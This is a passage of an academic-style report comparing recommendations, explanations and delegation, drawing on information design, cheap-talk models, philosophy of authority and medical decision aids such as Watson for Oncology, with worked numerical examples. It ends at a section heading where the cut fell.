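Theorem 4 also assumes that no model can be ruled out in advance. Yang and colleagues point out that theory can sometimes rule models out and make explanations useful again. Their example is a theory that a treatment's effect never falls as some characteristic x rises, so the worst effect must be at x = 0. The rule that joins the effects at x = 0 and x = 1 then shows a government concerned with the worst case what it needs to know, though the same rule could badly mislead a government concerned with the average. But the theory has to be true. A government that wrongly believed it of the harmful programme would see a line at +1 and conclude that nobody loses.

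An adviser could also avoid Theorems 4 and 5 by using an estimate with no fixed number of coefficients, such as a detailed curve of the effects. A minister would see the harmed group immediately on a graph of the effects by one characteristic, but no such graph exists for dozens of characteristics. Yang and colleagues accept that these estimates are harder to interpret.

### Why recommendations can replace other messages

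Game theorists have a more general argument for recommending an action, one that doesn't depend on worst cases. The decision maker takes some action whatever the adviser says, so the adviser could replace each message with the name of the action it leads her to take.

In the earlier example, the programme's average effect is equally likely to be −0.2, 0.2 or 0.5, and the government's cost is 0.1. Suppose the adviser says "adopt" if the effect is 0.2 or 0.5 and "reject" if it is −0.2, without reporting the number. When the government hears "adopt", it expects an effect of 0.35, which is above its cost, so it adopts. When it hears "reject", it knows the effect is −0.2, so it rejects. It would make the same choices if it were told the number.

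*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that any adviser with a single decision maker can replace messages with recommended actions without changing what that person does. If an action is the decision maker's best response to each of several messages, it is also the best response to learning only that the adviser would have sent one of them, so the adviser can merge those messages into one recommendation. The paper compares this result to the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson developed for situations in which people already have private information. Myerson also studied mediators who collect information from several players and pass it on. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) extends the analysis to advisers who have information that none of the players has.

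This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which favours the number. Blackwell compared signals across all possible decision makers, while the revelation principle applies when the adviser can design the recommendation for one decision maker. An adviser who knows that the government's cost is 0.1 need not use a cut-off of 0.3, which suits a different government.

Recommendations must also meet the obedience condition, which means that a decision maker who receives a recommendation can do no better than to follow it. Bergemann and Morris use the example of a firm deciding whether to invest when good and bad conditions are equally likely. In one version, investing pays 0.55 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, and not investing pays 0. If the adviser recommends investing with probability p in good conditions and q in bad ones, the firm will follow that recommendation only if 0.55p − q ≥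 0.

An adviser who wants the best for the firm sets p = 1 and q = 0, which gives the firm an expected payoff of 0.275. A government that only wants to maximize investment sets p = 1 and q = 0.55. The firm still does best to invest when the government tells it to, but its expected payoff is 0.275 − 0.275 = 0, the same as if it had no adviser.

An adviser can steer a decision towards their own interests without lying. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and wants to reach the right verdict. A prosecutor, who wants convictions, chooses what to investigate but must report the results honestly. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, half of whom are innocent. She is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as if she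 had acquitted everyone.

Under the revelation principle, an adviser can use recommendations to achieve any outcome that other messages could achieve with the same decision maker, whether or not the outcome is good for her. If the adviser shares her interests and knows her preferences, she gains nothing from also getting an explanation. But if the adviser has other aims, the fact that she follows the advice is no evidence that it serves her interests.

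What a decision maker already knows also limits how far recommendations can steer her. Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2016) describes a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from withdrawing her money from a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. If she gains 0.9 by staying with a solvent bank, loses 1 by staying with an insolvent one, and has no other information, the regulator can make recommendations she will follow under which she withdraws from an insolvent bank only 10 per cent of the time. If she has a tip that is right 70 per cent of the time, and the regulator knows what it is, that minimum rises to 43 per cent under their formula. A regulator who has to ask her about the tip is even more constrained, because the recommendations must also give her a reason to answer truthfully.

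Bergemann and Morris list several other assumptions behind the principle. The adviser can provide any information and commits to a rule in advance, there is only one adviser, the decision maker can use information without effort, and the situation is static. If using information took effort, the case for recommending would be stronger, since "adopt" is easier to use than a regression. If the situation could change, the case for explaining could be stronger, since a government whose cost changes next year can reuse the number 0.2 but not the word "adopt".

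### Recommendations that do no harm

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to people who want a better score from a predictive model. Its main example is a car insurer that sets premiums by predicting each customer's accident costs. A customer can lower her predicted cost by, for example, buying a safer car, but the change costs her something. In this report, the customer is the decision maker, although the paper uses that term for the insurer.

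In one of their examples, the insurer's model is g(x) = x² and a customer has x = 5, so her score is 25. The insurer explains the model with the straight line that touches the curve at that point, f(x) = 10x − 25. According to the line, lowering x by one unit saves her 10. Each of the first three units costs her 9, and going further costs much more, so she lowers x to 2. She pays 27 and expects to save 30. But her true score falls only from 25 to 4, a saving of 21, so she ends up 6 worse off. She loses because the line is accurate only near x = 5, and she moved too far from that point.

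Vo and colleagues prove that an approximation is safe for all customers, whatever their costs, only if it never overstates the gain from a change that would actually lower the score. The line fails this test because it shows a gain of 30 where the true gain is 21.

One proposal is for the insurer to recommend a specific change and state the score it would give the customer. If the insurer recommends x = 2 and truthfully states a score of 4, she can see that she would save 21 at a cost of 27, and make no change. If it recommends x = 4.5, she can lower her score to 20.25, saving 4.75 at a cost of 4.5. Her net gain of 0.25 is the most she can get from any change.

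In a simulation with 100 customers, a more refined local approximation of a different model led 49 per cent to make themselves worse off, and LIME led 95 per cent to do so. Recommendations harmed nobody, even though the researchers generated them at random.

This last result follows from how Vo and colleagues assume people behave. Each customer either makes the recommended change or does nothing, and makes the change only if the stated saving at least covers its cost. Nobody could lose under those conditions, however pointless the recommendation. Vo and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people who know nothing else about the model have little reason to try costly changes with unknown benefits. Even so, avoiding harm is a much weaker requirement than finding the best action.

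They also prove that recommendations of this kind can produce any set of harmless responses that other explanations could, as long as customers who look the same to the insurer and receive the same explanation respond the same way. Without that condition, three customers with identical records but different costs might make three different changes after seeing an approximation of the model, whereas a single recommendation gives them only two options, to follow it or to change nothing.

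The guarantee in this scheme depends on the recommendation including a fact about the model. If the insurer said only "move to 2", the customer could not compare the saving with a cost that only she knows. The results therefore support recommending an action and stating its consequences, which is partly an explanation, more than they support giving a bare instruction.

### Authority over action and belief

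Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives an influential account of when someone should let another person's verdict replace her own reasoning. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to establish one person's authority over another is to show that the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz also held that the directives should rest on those reasons, and that they replace the reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect the arbitrator to consider both sides, but they would defeat the purpose if they then weighed the ruling against their original arguments.

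The recommender passes this test for the worst-case government, because the government rejects only the harmful programme if it follows the recommendations but rejects both if it reasons from the regression line. The test also requires the adviser's aims to be close to the person's own, insofar as her reasons depend on her aims. An adviser who pursues different aims will not help her comply with those reasons, however much the adviser knows. Authority can also vary from person to person. Raz thought a government might have authority over most people on drug safety, but not over an expert pharmacologist.

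The main objection, which Stephen Darwall has pressed, is that someone doesn't gain a right to tell you what to do just because you would do better by following them. You may be wise to follow a good financial adviser's suggestions, but you don't wrong the adviser if you refuse. This is a serious problem for a theory of political authority. It matters less for recommendations, because they leave the choice with the decision maker, who needs only a good reason to follow them. Raz later added the condition that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. Many people would say that choosing the dose of a drug meets this condition and choosing a spouse does not.

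In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski applies this account to beliefs. She starts from the trust that everyone has to place in their own faculties, since nobody can check them without using them. If you trust yourself because you try conscientiously to reach the truth, then to be consistent you must also trust other people in whom you find the same qualities. If you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out yourself, that person's belief should replace your own reasons.

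Simple arithmetic shows how strong her argument from track records is. Suppose an adviser answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a minister answers 70 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 per cent of questions, and the adviser will be right in about 80 per cent of those disagreements. So whenever the minister overrules the adviser, the minister is probably wrong.

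The same arithmetic can test Lackey's objection to always deferring. The figures of 90 and 70 per cent are averages over many questions, and the minister may have conclusive evidence of her own on some of them. Suppose she follows her own view on the one question in ten where she feels certain and defers on the rest. Suppose also that the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of question. If she is always right when she feels certain, she gets 91 per cent of all questions right, compared with 90 per cent if she always defers. If she is right only half the time when she feels certain, she gets 86 per cent. She gains by overruling the adviser only if she is right more than 90 per cent of the time when she feels certain.

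## Whether a recommendation can contain the decision maker's preferences

Comparing a minister with an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time makes sense only when the right answer is the same for everyone. Whether to have a medical treatment depends partly on the patient's preferences, just as the right advice about the umbrella depended on the walker's preferences as well as the forecast. Even an honest adviser who knows everything about the treatment can get the patient's preferences wrong.

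### An honest adviser who assumes the wrong preferences

Suppose a treatment succeeds with probability p. The adviser can work out p for each patient, but the patient can't, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Success is worth 1 to her. The side effects occur whether or not the treatment succeeds, and c is how much she minds them on the same scale. Treating is worth p − c on average and not treating is worth 0, so she should have the treatment when p is above c. So c is the lowest chance of success for which she would accept the side effects.

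The adviser wants what is best for her but assumes that c is 0.3, and so says "treat" whenever p exceeds 0.3. If her c is really 0.6, this advice is right when p is above 0.6 and when it is below 0.3. In between, the adviser recommends a treatment that she ought to refuse, and she loses c − p by having it. That loss is 0.3 when p is 0.3 and shrinks steadily to nothing when p reaches 0.6. Over all values of p, it adds up to the area of a triangle whose base and height are both c − 0.3:

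loss from following = (c − 0.3)² / 2.

For c = 0.6 this is 0.045. If she knew p, she would have the treatment only when p was above c, and would gain p − c each time. Those gains also form a triangle, with area (1 − c)²/2, or 0.08. Following the advice is therefore worth 0.08 − 0.045 = 0.035.

| How much the patient minds the side effects | Knowing p | Following the advice | Ignoring the advice |
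|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.2 |
| c = 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.035 | 0 |
| c = 0.7 | 0.045 | −0.035 | 0 |

A patient who ignores the advice knows only that p averages 0.5, so she accepts the treatment if her c is below 0.5 and refuses it otherwise. The patient with c = 0.7 would do better ignoring the advice than following it.

The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors cause little loss. Under a recommendation based on a c of 0.3, a patient whose c is 0.4 loses 0.005, and one whose c is 0.7 loses 16 times as much. The same formula applies to patients whose c is below 0.3, who lose by missing treatments they would have wanted.

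### When "treat" is worth following

This advice meets the obedience condition if the patient's c is between 0.15 and 0.65. When she hears "treat", she learns only that p is between 0.3 and 1, with an average of 0.65. Treatment is then worth 0.65 − c to her, so she should follow the advice only if her c is at most 0.65. When she hears "don't treat", p averages 0.15, so she should have the treatment anyway if her c is below 0.15. Although the advice is worth following for anyone within this range, it is exactly right only for someone with a c of 0.3.

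A patient can use this condition to protect herself only if she knows what the adviser has assumed. If her c is 0.7 and she knows the adviser's threshold, she refuses the treatment and gets 0, as she would without advice. If she instead believes the adviser has taken her own preferences into account, she takes "treat" to mean that p is above 0.7 and averages 0.85, so she expects to gain 0.15. In fact p averages 0.65 when the adviser says "treat", so she loses an average of 0.05 each time she accepts. The adviser says "treat" seven times in ten, so her average over all cases is the −0.035 in the table.

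Even a patient who knows the threshold may get much less from the advice than she could. If her c is 0.6, she should follow the advice, but she gets less than half of the benefit she would get from knowing p, because the adviser makes the same recommendation when p is 0.4 as when it is 0.9.

Yang and colleagues cite studies in which people in criminal justice, medicine and finance overrode a model's recommendations, and connect this to the difficulty of building people's preferences into them. Overriding is sometimes right, as when the patient with c = 0.7 refuses. But an override doesn't show that the person's preferences were the reason for it.

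### One recommendation for many people

An adviser who has to use one rule for many patients can't avoid errors about some of them. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have c = 0.3, half have c = 0.6, and all follow the hospital's advice. The hospital knows each patient's p but uses one threshold for everyone. With a threshold of 0.3, the patients with c = 0.6 lose an average of 0.045 each, or 0.0225 averaged across all patients. With a threshold of 0.45, which isn't exactly right for any patient, both groups lose an average of only about 0.011 each.

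In general, if the hospital uses a threshold t, the average loss is

½ × [variance of c + (t − average c)²].

The best single threshold is therefore the average c, but the average loss is still half the variance of c. If every c from 0 to 1 is equally common, this loss is about 0.042, a quarter of the 0.167 that patients would gain on average if they knew p.

In *The welfare impact of recommendation algorithms*, Doval and Smolin (2025) study a harder version of the problem, in which a third party uses information from an algorithm to choose actions that affect a varied population. They show how to calculate every combination of average payoffs that some algorithm could produce for the different groups. In one example, workers belong to two equally large groups, A and B. Half of each group has high ability, worth 1 to an employer, and half has low ability, worth 0. Employers pay each worker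 a wage equal to the worker's expected ability, given the algorithm's output.

Suppose the algorithm gives the same label to low-ability workers from A and high-ability workers from B, and reveals everyone else's ability. Workers with the shared label earn ½. Group A earns an average of ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, while group B earns ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼. No algorithm could do better for A or worse for B. The average wage across both groups is ½ under every algorithm, so one group can gain only what the other loses. If the algorithm can use data on ability but not on group membership, both groups earn ½ on average whatever it reveals.

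Knowing people's preferences wouldn't help here, because every worker wants the same thing, a higher wage. The hospital's problem is easier. If it gave each patient advice based on her own c, some patients would gain and none would lose, but finding out each patient's c is difficult.

### Fixed values in a treatment-ranking system

IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments for individual cancer patients, using their records, the medical literature and training by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. It marked each option green for recommended, amber for worth considering or red for not recommended. In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) objects that it ranked treatments by disease-free survival for every patient, though some patients value other things more than living as long as possible. She also worries that doctors and patients would take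 the ranking for the medically correct answer and not notice that it depended on a value judgement.

In the treatment example, an adviser who cares only about success acts as if c were 0 and says "treat" whenever the treatment has any chance of working. The patient therefore learns nothing about p from the advice. A patient with c = 0.6 who followed it would always have the treatment and lose 0.1 on average. Watson was less extreme because it compared several treatments and gave doctors separate information about their toxic effects, which they could use to depart from the ranking.

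McDougall considers the objection that patients can apply their values after seeing the system's ranked list of treatments. She replies that their values should determine the ranking from the start, because patients have a smaller part in the decision if they can only react to a finished list. She proposes "value-flexible" design, in which the system ranks treatments by each patient's goals. She thinks such a system could improve on current practice by prompting doctors and patients to discuss what the patient wants.

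Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that her criticism applies to one version of one product. He thinks machine learning and large data sets could take account of differences between patients better than overworked oncologists can. He also says that Watson supplies evidence-based advice, while the doctor and patient still decide together. He thinks patients should take part in the decision but not in producing the advice. He adds that human doctors can also bias patients by the way they present advice, so machines did not create this problem.

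McDougall answered in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she had described opportunities as well as risks. A later chapter by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, *Ethics of medical AI*, comes somewhat closer to her position on the difference between advice and decisions. It points out that a system producing a prioritised list has already proposed a solution, so people can give the system anything from very little influence to full control.

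The obedience condition supports McDougall on this point. Leaving the choice with the patient protects her only if she knows what values the advice assumes, and McDougall objects that the values built into Watson were hidden as well as fixed. If patients had known that Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival alone, they could have allowed for that, even if the system did not adapt to each of them.

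Di Nucci also worries that including the patient's point of view might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. If a system uses a patient's c of 0.7 and recommends against treatment, the doctor can't tell whether p is 0.1, in which case hardly anyone should have the treatment, or 0.65, in which case many other patients should. But the system could avoid this by reporting both p and c with its recommendation. The doctor could then check the medical estimate, and the patient could correct the estimate of her preferences.

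### What doctors assume about patients

A system that learns from doctors' choices will also learn their assumptions about patients' preferences. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) argues that these assumptions are often wrong, and calls this preference misdiagnosis. According to figures it cites, doctors believed that 71 per cent of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but 7 per cent did. Doctors also believed that 96 per cent of breast cancer patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59 per cent did.

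The article illustrates why such errors go unnoticed with two imaginary women who have breast surgery. Linda did not have cancer. Someone had mixed up her biopsy results, and the hospital starts an inquiry. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer. She later learns that a friend chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first, and wishes she had done the same. Nobody investigates, because the hospital recorded her operation as a success. More data of that kind would improve the hospital's estimate of p but would not show that it had the wrong c.

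Two of the article's writers had a stake in the remedy, decision aids, which are tools that set out the options for patients. One had received fees for work on the content of such aids, and the other had founded a group that promotes one-page versions. The figures also compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with what patients said, and a doctor who is wrong about the average patient may still understand a particular one.

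Doctors who are unsure what a patient wants may ask themselves what they would do in the patient's place. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, reviewed 37 studies that compared doctors' own preferences with patients'. Some of these studies asked for a threshold much like c. In a Dutch study of endometrial cancer, doctors would accept adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy if it raised the chance of surviving five years by 5 per cent, while patients wanted 10 per cent. A doctor who used the doctors' threshold would recommend the combined treatment to many patients who would rather not have it.

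But a doctor couldn't correct for this simply by assuming that patients dislike treatment more than doctors do. In a Canadian study of rectal cancer, patients would avoid surgery even if the chance of the tumour growing back locally was as high as 20 per cent, while doctors would accept a chance of only 5 per cent. In an Australian study of lung cancer, doctors and patients had the same thresholds for accepting chemotherapy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in studies of this type, patients were generally willing to accept a treatment with less benefit or more risk than doctors would, the opposite of what the Dutch study found.

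Doctors and patients also disagree about actual decisions. *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* (Graus, Broekman and colleagues, 2026) followed patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer at ten Dutch hospitals. Among those who recorded a preference in an online decision aid, 37 per cent preferred a different option from their doctor. The options were usually two kinds of chemotherapy, or supportive care without treating the cancer, so some of these disagreements may have been about which chemotherapy to have. The doctor may also have had a medical reason that the patient had not considered.

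These disagreements make some of the early evidence on Watson hard to interpret. Di Nucci and colleagues describe a study in India in which Watson agreed with oncologists on 96 per cent of lung cancers and 81 per cent of colon cancers, and one in Thailand in which it agreed on 83 per cent of all cases. Both studies counted a case as agreement if the oncologists' choice was among Watson's green or amber options. IBM funded the first study, and IBM employees co-wrote the second. Even without these problems, agreement with doctors couldn't show that Watson served patients. Two advisers who both assume that c is 0.3 will always agree, but their advice will mislead a patient whose c is 0.7.

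Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose a better test, borrowed from research on decision aids, which is to measure how well the treatment fits the patient's own values (value-congruence). *Measuring decision quality* reports a measure of this type for breast cancer surgery. Its postal survey, which 440 patients answered after treatment, found that 89 per cent of patients had received the surgery that matched their goals. This is much more reassuring than the figures on doctors' beliefs, although some patients may have adjusted their stated goals to fit the surgery they had already had.

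A high rate of matching can also hide serious errors. In the treatment example, the adviser gives the right advice 70 per cent of the time to a patient with c = 0.6 and 60 per cent of the time to a patient with c = 0.7, yet the second patient would be better off ignoring it. A survey would have to measure how much the mismatched patients lost as well as how many there were.

### Preferences that patients have not yet formed

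A patient may not know her c when an adviser asks for it. Many patients have never thought about how much they would mind a particular side effect, and some don't know that the treatment has it. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* cites a finding that 40 per cent fewer patients wanted surgery for benign prostate disease once they knew about the risk of sexual dysfunction. In a British randomised trial of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding, 48 per cent had surgery under ordinary care, compared with 38 per cent of those who received a decision aid and an interview to clarify their preferences. In a Toronto trial of patients with stable angina, a decision aid reduced the share who preferred surgery from 75 to 58 per cent.

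These patients may have learned something about p, about the side effects or about both, and we can't tell which from the figures. But if a patient stops wanting surgery once she hears about an important side effect, her earlier preference was a poor guide to what she wants. The article therefore says that doctors should work out what a patient would choose if she were fully informed. To do that, they usually have to explain the options and see how she reacts before recommending one.

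Even after someone explains to a patient that a drug causes numbness, she can be wrong about how much it will bother her a year later. Patients with chronic illnesses also change their priorities as they try treatments and their health changes. Deciding which of a person's changing preferences an adviser should serve is part of deciding what her interests are.

### Asking, giving the probability and advising conditionally

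The most direct remedy is to ask the patient for c and use her answer as the threshold. If her answer is 0.1 too low, the loss is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, so even a rough answer is far better than assuming 0.3 for someone whose c is 0.7. She has no reason to misstate c to an adviser who will use it only to help her, since the true figure gets her the best advice.

Asking patients for their priorities is not enough, because a patient who says that survival comes first has not said how much nausea she would accept for a given gain in survival. Researchers therefore ask for thresholds, as in the Dutch study, or use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments with different benefits and side effects. *Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects* describes patients' values as private information that decision aids can help to bring out. It mentions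 aids that include such experiments for people having knee replacements and people with early rheumatoid arthritis. The experiments take effort from the patient, and the adviser has to trust that she would choose the same way between real treatments.

Doctors also have to ask patients what they prefer. In the study by Graus and colleagues, 97 per cent of the clinicians who answered a survey valued making decisions jointly with patients, but only 42 per cent said they consistently did so.

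An adviser can instead tell the patient p and leave the choice to her, just as governments with different costs could all use the programme's average effect. She only has to judge whether c is above or below p. If p is 0.9, a patient who can't decide whether her c is 0.6 or 0.7 should have the treatment either way. Her choice is hard only when p is close to c, and then a mistake does little harm. If c is 0.7 and p is 0.65, accepting the treatment leaves her 0.05 worse off than declining it.

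She does need to understand p, but patients often have mistaken beliefs about what a treatment will do. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* mentions an American study of patients having a procedure to open narrowed arteries for stable heart disease. Nearly 90 per cent believed it would reduce their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not. Real decisions also involve several probabilities, such as those of various side effects and different lengths of survival.

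The Dutch decision aid shows how much work this can take. Patients received a one-page summary and could then use an online tool at home, usually during a pause of about four days before the decision. Sixty per cent used the tool, typically in one or two sessions with a median length of 50 minutes. Some of the others expected it to be too confronting or had already made up their minds. Among patients who returned a survey, 94 per cent said the aid had made the decision easier. But fewer than a third of those who had agreed to take part returned one, and they may have been the patients who liked the aid most.

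The adviser can also make the recommendation conditional on the patient's preferences. If p is 0.55, the adviser could say "have the treatment if you would accept these side effects for a 55 per cent chance of success, and otherwise don't". This contains exactly the same information as p, but it also tells the patient what to compare p with. A simpler version uses only three pieces of advice:

- If p is above two thirds, "have the treatment".
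- If p is between one third and two thirds, "have the treatment if you would accept the side effects for an even chance of success".
- If p is below one third, "don't have the treatment".

The adviser doesn't need to know c to give this advice, and the patient has to answer at most one question about herself.

| Kind of help | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.7 | What the patient has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
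| Advice that assumes c = 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.035 | −0.035 | Follow it |
| Advice based on her own answer, if it is 0.1 too low | 0.24 | 0.075 | 0.04 | Put a number on c |
| The value of p | 0.245 | 0.08 | 0.045 | Understand p and compare it with c |
| The three pieces of conditional advice | 0.244 | 0.078 | 0.044 | Judge whether an even chance would be enough |

The conditional advice serves all of these patients almost as well as knowing p. Anyone with a c between one sixth and five sixths can safely follow it and loses at most about 0.014 compared with knowing p. Patients outside that range still get bad advice. Someone who would refuse the treatment even at a 90 per cent chance of success should ignore an unconditional "have the treatment", so the adviser should also state what the unconditional advice assumes.

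So a recommendation can allow for preferences the adviser doesn't know, if it states when they matter. This is easy in the example because one number covers all the side effects. A treatment that might cause both numbness and infertility would need a condition for each, or a question about the two together. With several more side effects, the advice would become as long as the explanation it was meant to replace.

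*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* recommends combining these methods in one conversation. The doctor first tells the patient that there is a choice and that it depends on what matters to her, then explains the options and watches how she responds. If she asks what to do, the doctor checks that they have understood her priorities before recommending anything, and waits if they are still unsure. The article insists that patients who ask for a recommendation should get one, and that nobody should think less of them for asking.

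Some patients are too ill or frightened for such a conversation, and the doctor then has to guess. The article suggests starting from data on what similar patients wanted once they were well informed, though in 2012, when it appeared, it described such data as "sparse to non-existent". In the treatment example, using the average c of a group of similar patients still leaves a loss of half the variance within that group, so the guess is better when the patients in the group are more alike.

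## How far an adviser's aims may differ before advice or delegation stops paying

The adviser who assumed that the patient's c was 0.3 would have changed the advice on learning that it was 0.7. An adviser whose aims differ from the decision maker's would not have changed it, and may also misreport the facts. A decision maker who knows that their aims differ can discount what the adviser tells her, but the adviser can foresee this and exaggerate more.

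### Why a biased adviser can give only vague advice

Suppose a minister has to set the budget for a training scheme. Her ideal budget, in hundreds of millions of pounds, is θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The head of the agency that runs the scheme knows θ, but he likes running a large agency and wants a larger budget, θ + b. Each of them loses the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one they want. He can tell her anything without penalty and she can't check it, which economists call cheap talk. This is the standard example of the model introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

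Without advice, the minister does best to set a budget of 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If b is 0.1 and she takes exact figures at face value, the head will report 0.6 when θ is 0.5. If she subtracts 0.1 from every figure, he will report 0.7 instead. He gains by exaggerating enough to undo any correction and get his extra 0.1, so she can't rely on exact figures.

She may still be able to believe a vaguer claim. Suppose he tells her only whether θ is below or above a cut-off t.

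1. If she believes him, she sets the budget in the middle of the range he names. This is t/2 after "below" and (1 + t)/2 after "above".
2. When θ is exactly t, he wants t + b. He must then be indifferent between the two budgets, since otherwise he would lie when θ was slightly to one side of t. So t + b must be halfway between them.
3. The halfway point is t/2 + 1/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

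With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. If θ is 0.25, the head wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below 0.3". He would like to exaggerate slightly, but his only possible lie, "above 0.3", would raise the budget too far.

The average squared distance from the middle of a range of width w is w²/12, so the minister's average loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. The advice removes more than half of the loss she would have had without it.

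If b is 0.05, the head can credibly distinguish three ranges, with breaks at about 0.13 and 0.47. The lowest range is the narrowest, because a low figure is easier to believe from someone who wants more money. If b is 0.25 or more, the formula puts the cut-off at or below 0, so nothing he says is credible.

Sobel and Crawford prove that, for a much wider class of preferences, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth. In the MIT lecture *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) shows why the number of ranges is limited. At the boundary between two messages, the budget the minister wants and the budget the head wants must both lie between the budgets that the two messages lead to. The budgets that result from different messages are therefore at least b apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1.

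The loss of 0.031 is the best this kind of advice can achieve. The minister could also ignore the head, who would then have no reason to say anything useful, but both prefer the informative outcome. The head's average loss is always the minister's plus b², so the head would also gain if he could commit to telling the truth, as the prosecutor in the earlier example could.

She might do better by asking a second person who also knows θ. Wolitzky describes a way to get the whole truth from two biased advisers. If their reports agree, she acts on them, and if they differ, she chooses an extreme budget that both dislike. Neither adviser then gains by lying when the other tells the truth, provided the range of possible budgets is large compared with their biases. But an honest mistake by either adviser would also lead to the extreme budget.

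### Why delegation can be better than advice

If the minister lets the head set the budget, he sets it at θ + 0.1. She loses 0.1² = 0.01, about a third of what she loses when she asks for his advice and decides herself. His bias is the same in both cases, but he uses everything he knows when he makes the decision.

Dessein (2002) proves a general version of this result in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. A principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the situation. The table gives the minister's average loss for several values of b. The last column shows the loss when the head may choose any budget up to 1 − b, the best cap the minister can set.

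| Head's bias b | Deciding alone | Asking for advice | Delegating freely | Delegating with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When the adviser's bias, b, is small, the decision maker loses much less by delegating than by asking for advice. The loss from delegating is b², while the loss from advice is roughly b/3. With b = 0.01, she loses 0.0001 by delegating and about 0.0033 by asking.

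At b = 0.3, advice is worthless and unrestricted delegation gives her a larger expected loss than deciding alone, so of these three options she should set the budget herself. But a bias of 0.3 is large only because she already knows a good deal about θ. If θ could be anywhere from 0 to 2, her expected loss would be 0.333 from deciding alone and still 0.090 from delegating.

The figure of 0.090 also depends on the head being allowed to set budgets above 1, which the minister knows are too high. If she forbids them, her loss falls to 0.072. A cap of 0.7 reduces it to 0.054, and a cap of 1 − b is better than deciding alone for every b below 0.5. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, point out that an upper limit on the agent's discretion is better than full delegation throughout Dessein's setting. So limited delegation may still be worthwhile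 when the bias rules out both advice and full delegation.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One difference from a cap is that the minister sets a cap before she learns anything but uses a veto in response to a proposal. The head then has a reason to choose his proposal for what it will lead her to believe, the same problem that arises with advice.

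Delegation also requires her to keep her word. If the head sets a budget of 0.6, she can work out that θ is 0.5 and will want to cut the budget by 0.1. If he expects her to do that, his budgets become mere claims, and she can learn no more about θ from them than from his advice.

### When advice is as good as delegation

Dessein's result assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias, that the agent knows everything relevant, and that the principal has no private information. The patients in the earlier examples did have private information, since only they knew how much they minded the side effects. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof note that if the principal is unsure of the agent's bias, advice becomes more informative, and either advice or delegation may be better.

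The budget example also allows any number of possible actions. When there are only two, as in the treatment example, delegation loses its advantage. When the adviser assumed a c of 0.3, the patient with c = 0.6 did best to follow the advice, so letting the adviser decide would have made no difference to her. The patient with c = 0.7 did better to refuse. The right to refuse therefore protects the second patient without harming the first, as long as both know the adviser's threshold.

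Whether advice or delegation works better can also depend on whether the adviser has to gather information first. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to learn about his own ideal action and the decision maker's. If he has the power to decide, he learns which action he would like best and takes it. If he can only advise, he knows that the decision maker will discount advice based on that information. Under some conditions in their model, he therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and advice then beats delegation.

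*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) finds that a difference of opinion can even make delegation more valuable. A principal who already leans towards one action and can hire an agent to investigate and decide does best with someone who leans the same way, but less strongly. A more undecided agent gathers more information, and this outweighs the harm from the disagreement. For example, a minister who is nearly sure a programme should go ahead may do better with a mildly favourable official than with one who shares her confidence and sees little point in checking.

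### What managers and workers do in the laboratory

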